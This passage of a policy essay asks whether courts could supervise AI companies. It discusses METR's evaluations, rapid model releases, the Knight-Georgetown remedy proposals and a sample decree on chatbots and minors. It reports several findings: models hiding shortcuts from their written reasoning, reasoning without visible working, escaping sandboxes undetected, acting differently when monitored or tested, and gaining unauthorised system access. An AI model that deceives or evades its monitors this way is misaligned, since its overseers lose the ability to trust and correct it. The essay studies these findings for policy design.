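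A court could order the company to hand over the full version and keep it confidential, as the judge in the Google search case did for the technical committee's work. This would answer part of the criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges points out that similar ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a firm.

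Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). But the arrangement is voluntary and has been tried only with a willing company. METR acknowledged in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Defendants in structural cases often try to game reviews. At Rikers, for example, officials withheld information from a monitor who had a legal right to it.

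Courts also can't supply a method that nobody has invented. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. A monitor with a court order would have had the same trouble. Finding out whether a chatbot flirts with a 14-year-old is much easier, because it takes only a clear definition, enough conversations and people to read them. The expertise gap is therefore fairly narrow for a product's behaviour towards its users, but very wide for deciding when a company may safely start developing models again, which Florida's request would ask a judge to do.

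### A five-year decree and a twelve-week model

METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5 twelve weeks before its evaluation of Mythos 5.1. At that pace, Anthropic would release about 21 more versions during a five-year decree. Police monitors sometimes report on incidents almost two years after they happened, and by then Anthropic would have replaced the model about eight times. It would release five versions in the 15 months that passed between Apple's new app store rules and the contempt ruling.

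The older cases mostly lasted so long for reasons that don't apply to AI development. Jails needed new buildings, and police departments had to retrain thousands of officers and buy software that cities couldn't afford. Meta, by contrast, reached the final level of its targets for housing ads within eight months of the start of measurement. A decree on a chatbot is more likely to become obsolete than to take decades to carry out.

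Fast releases also make past compliance a weaker guide to future compliance. A jail that has complied for two years will probably have the same building and most of the same guards next year, whereas a chatbot that passed its test in June may be replaced by September. Its record is then evidence of how carefully the company prepares its models, but the next model still needs its own test. A judge deciding when to end the decree should therefore count successful releases as well as months of compliance.

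Some models never reach the public. In July, at the cut-off date for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company was using its most capable model only internally. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their systems. A court order limited to released products would miss those risks. That gap matters little for an order meant to protect teenagers from a chatbot, but it is serious for one meant to stop a model from breaking into other organisations' computers during training.

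### When training changes the evidence

Training an AI model can produce misleading evidence without anyone intending it. By contrast, a prison guard who leaves a stabbing out of his report knows he is omitting it, and a lawyer can ask him about it under oath.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Much of the improvement visible in the model's reasoning was therefore illusory. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

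The threat of fines in Arizona led staff to cancel and resubmit referrals, and a court supervising an AI company could easily make a similar mistake. If a judge fined the company whenever an inspector found something alarming in a model's recorded reasoning, the company would have a strong incentive to train the model's reasoning to look harmless. The fines should instead depend on what the model does, and the reasoning should remain available as evidence.

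AISI studies how far overseers can rely on such evidence. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

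A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives AISI's main figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's working would then have nothing to read. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

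AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% figure excludes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The results suggest that a monitoring method written into a five-year decree could become much less reliable before the decree ends, even if the company complies fully. They don't measure how often a product misbehaves in ordinary use.

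Tests have a related weakness, because a model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. AISI found that some models behaved differently when they were being monitored. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limitation of its own risk assessment, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This is a bigger problem for some orders than for others. A chance to escape from a laboratory is hard to imitate convincingly. An inspector can more easily imitate a bored teenager, by using an ordinary account, writing as teenagers write and spreading the conversation over several days.

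### What makes AI companies easier to supervise

The large AI companies have the money to comply and, like Apple, can change their products within days.

AI developers also keep far better records than the institutions courts have tried to reform. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to review, and the review found no other case as serious.

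No jail could re-examine its past so thoroughly. But Anthropic's first search missed a recorded incident, which the company found because it was preparing to show its records to outsiders. A court would also want someone else to check a sample of the results, since Anthropic used its own model as the reviewer.

An AI company can also slow down or stop. As Cotra notes, both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, to improve safety. A prison can't pause in the same way, because its prisoners have to go somewhere. If a chatbot fails a test, the company can restore the previous version or switch the chatbot off for minors the same day. A decree can require either step automatically after a failed test, without a contempt hearing.

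An order to halt all training would be a much less targeted remedy. It would cost a company enormous sums and could delay safety fixes, so a judge would be reluctant to issue it and the company might not believe the threat. Because the company would carry out the halt itself, the court would need its own way to confirm that training had stopped, perhaps from records of electricity and chip use.

### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

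In May 2026 the Knight-Georgetown Institute and two partner organisations published the most detailed proposals so far for court orders against chatbot and social media companies. Chapman and colleagues sort the proposals into changes to the product, tools for users and changes to how the company is run, and recommend combining all three.

Chapman and colleagues would start by banning the features that caused the harm, such as chatbot replies that use emotional manipulation to keep a person talking. Where a ban would go too far, they prefer safer default settings, because most users never change a default. For example, minors would get a chatbot that doesn't imitate a human unless someone changes the setting, which an inspector can check by opening an account. They expect less from parental controls and reporting tools, which few people use. They leave out staff training because Federal Trade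 Commission orders have required it for years without any sign that it improves design. They also leave out remedies that depend on users' consent, because people who constantly see requests for permission stop thinking about them.

Their most useful idea for a judge is the universal holdout, in which a company keeps a randomly chosen group of users on a version without its new features and compares them with everyone else. This would provide a fair comparison with what would have happened without the features, which the studies of schools and prisons had to approximate. If teenagers with a new chatbot feature slept an hour less than those without it, the company could hardly attribute the difference to the kind of teenager who uses chatbots.

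Holdouts work best for common effects. Suppose that one teenager in 10,000 suffers a serious harm each year with a feature, and one in 20,000 without it. If New Mexico's 195,000 teenage Instagram users were divided equally, there would be about ten cases in the group with the feature and five in the group without it, a gap that often arises by chance. The company would also be testing its own product. Chapman and colleagues partly address that concern by asking for surveys run by an independent body.

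They also want an independent monitor, regular reports and periodic audits by qualified outsiders. Facebook's record supports giving auditors real access, because its privacy assessors reported gaps only once they had to gather their own evidence. Legal protection for outside researchers is a cheaper safeguard. The academics who tested Meta's housing advertisements spent less than $1,500 and found problems that the official reviews were not designed to find.

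The proposal to align pay and performance goals with the order is harder to assess. It addresses a real cause of trouble, because Apple's chief executive sided with the finance team when the company was deciding how to comply. But a bonus scheme depends on numbers, and employees would have a personal reason to game them. A judge would also have to supervise the company's internal management, which is close to the role the New Mexico court refused.

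The review of past remedies behind these proposals shows what courts and agencies have been willing to order, but it doesn't measure whether the orders worked. One of the partners, Tech Justice Law, also represents people suing chatbot companies. The proposals are well informed, but they come from one side, and a defendant would propose its own remedies.

### A sample decree on chatbots and minors

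The following draft covers one kind of harm. It is for an invented company that has agreed to settle, and the settlement avoids most of the legal limits on design orders.

1. The chatbot must not take part in romantic or sexual role play with a user whom the company knows or estimates to be under 18. An annex gives 50 sample conversations and marks each as allowed or forbidden. Helping with a love poem and answering questions about sexual health are allowed.
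2. A tester whom the judge appoints and the company pays will hold 3,000 conversations meant to draw out forbidden replies, using accounts that belong to simulated teenagers. The chatbot passes if it gives none.
3. The tester will also make 1,000 allowed requests. The chatbot may refuse no more than 5% of them.
4. The tester will keep the prompts secret and write new ones for each test. The company may not try to identify the tester's accounts or train on their conversations, but it may see every conversation that the tester marks as a failure and dispute the marking.
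5. The company must pass both tests before it gives minors a new model. Until then, it must keep them on the last version that passed or switch the chatbot off for them.
6. The decree ends when six new models in a row have passed at the first attempt over at least two years. It ends after five years in any case, unless the state proves a continuing violation.

The judge would approve the sample conversations, the testing method and the two limits, so the tester would measure compliance without writing the rules. Judge Pauley's objection to the New York housing decree should not apply, and neither should Judge Biedscheid's objection to a monitor who chooses what to measure.

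The limit in the second term is stricter than it looks, because a chatbot that gave a forbidden reply in 0.1% of such conversations would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of producing 3,000 clean results in a row. A clean run of that length therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate near 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this bound.

That bound covers only the kinds of conversation that the tester tried, so it doesn't apply to a trick that teenagers discover and the tester never thought of. It also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 tests were 30 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, they might be worth little more than 30 tests, which would put the bound near 10%. The tester should keep collecting new approaches from users' complaints and from real conversations with the names removed.

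Requiring a perfect score also penalizes very good chatbots. One that fails once in 5,000 conversations, a fifth of the 0.1% rate, would pass a 3,000-conversation test only 55% of the time. Its chance of passing six in a row would be less than 3%, so the company would almost never earn an early end to the decree, even with a chatbot this reliable.

A larger test would fix most of this. With 10,000 conversations and up to four failures allowed, the very good chatbot would pass about 95% of the time and have a 72% chance of passing six tests in a row. A chatbot that failed in 0.1% of conversations would pass only about 3% of the time. The parties should use the larger test, which four people could finish in about three weeks if each conversation took three minutes to read. Adults could use the new model in the meantime.

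The decree also has to prevent the company from repeating the test until it passes by chance. Under the 3,000-conversation rule, a chatbot with a 0.1% failure rate would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The tester should report every attempt, and the company should have to change the chatbot before each new one.

Companies also make small changes between models, such as adjusting a filter or a chatbot's standing instructions. A full test after each change would be impractical, but a daily test of 150 conversations would have about a 95% chance of detecting a serious fault that raised the failure rate to 2%.

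A dishonest company could still look for the tester's accounts, because its servers receive every test prompt. To deter this, the judge would need to order occasional searches of the company's records. The tests also assume that the company knows which users are minors. The tester could register some simulated teenagers as adults to see whether the company notices, but the decree would then need a separate limit for failures to identify minors.

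The hardest choice is the 0.1% limit. With the invented usage figures in the earlier New Mexico example, it would allow about two forbidden replies a day in that state alone. An attorney general may not want to sign a document that allows any. But some failures would still happen under a flat ban, and nobody would know how many were too many until a judge decided.

### Courts, regulators and damages

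Damages are the simplest alternative. The company decides how to change its product, so no judge has to understand a model or supervise the company. Chapman and colleagues argue from the history of tobacco, medicines and e-cigarettes that money alone rarely changes how an industry behaves, especially when companies can pay out of profits. The effect depends heavily on the size of the payment. Meta would need only days to earn what it owes in the New Mexico child safety case, but the $25 billion in the state's other case is about five months' profit. A company that expected several penalties of that size would have good reason to redesign its product without being told how.

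Damages come after the harm, and they work badly when victims don't know what harmed them or can't prove it. The threat of a lawsuit would also be too weak a deterrent for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, because the company couldn't pay in full. Of the harms in this section, this last problem applies mainly to the dangers METR studies and hardly at all to a chatbot's conversations with teenagers.

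A regulator could act before anyone was hurt, employ experts permanently and set one rule for every company. A court waits for someone to sue and then controls only the defendant, which is why Biedscheid left autoplay and age checks to legislators. But regulators have also failed. The federal housing department rarely used its powers over New York's public housing, and the Federal Trade Commission let Facebook choose and pay an assessor who missed the problem. A new government can also change a regulator's priorities, whereas it needs a judge's permission to end a decree.

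AISI has much of the expertise that a regulator would need, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. American courts have strong powers but little technical knowledge. Congress could use a subpoena to find out what companies know, without requiring a judge to decide how to respond. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow AI progress, and backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

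Courts could borrow standards from an expert body, as they did from the corrections profession. AISI hopes the best practice it is developing will later inform formal technical standards, which a judge could order a company to meet. The prison cases give a reason for caution, because officials there helped to define success. AISI plans to develop its best practice with the AI companies, so a judge who adopted it would need to ask how much influence the defendant had over it.
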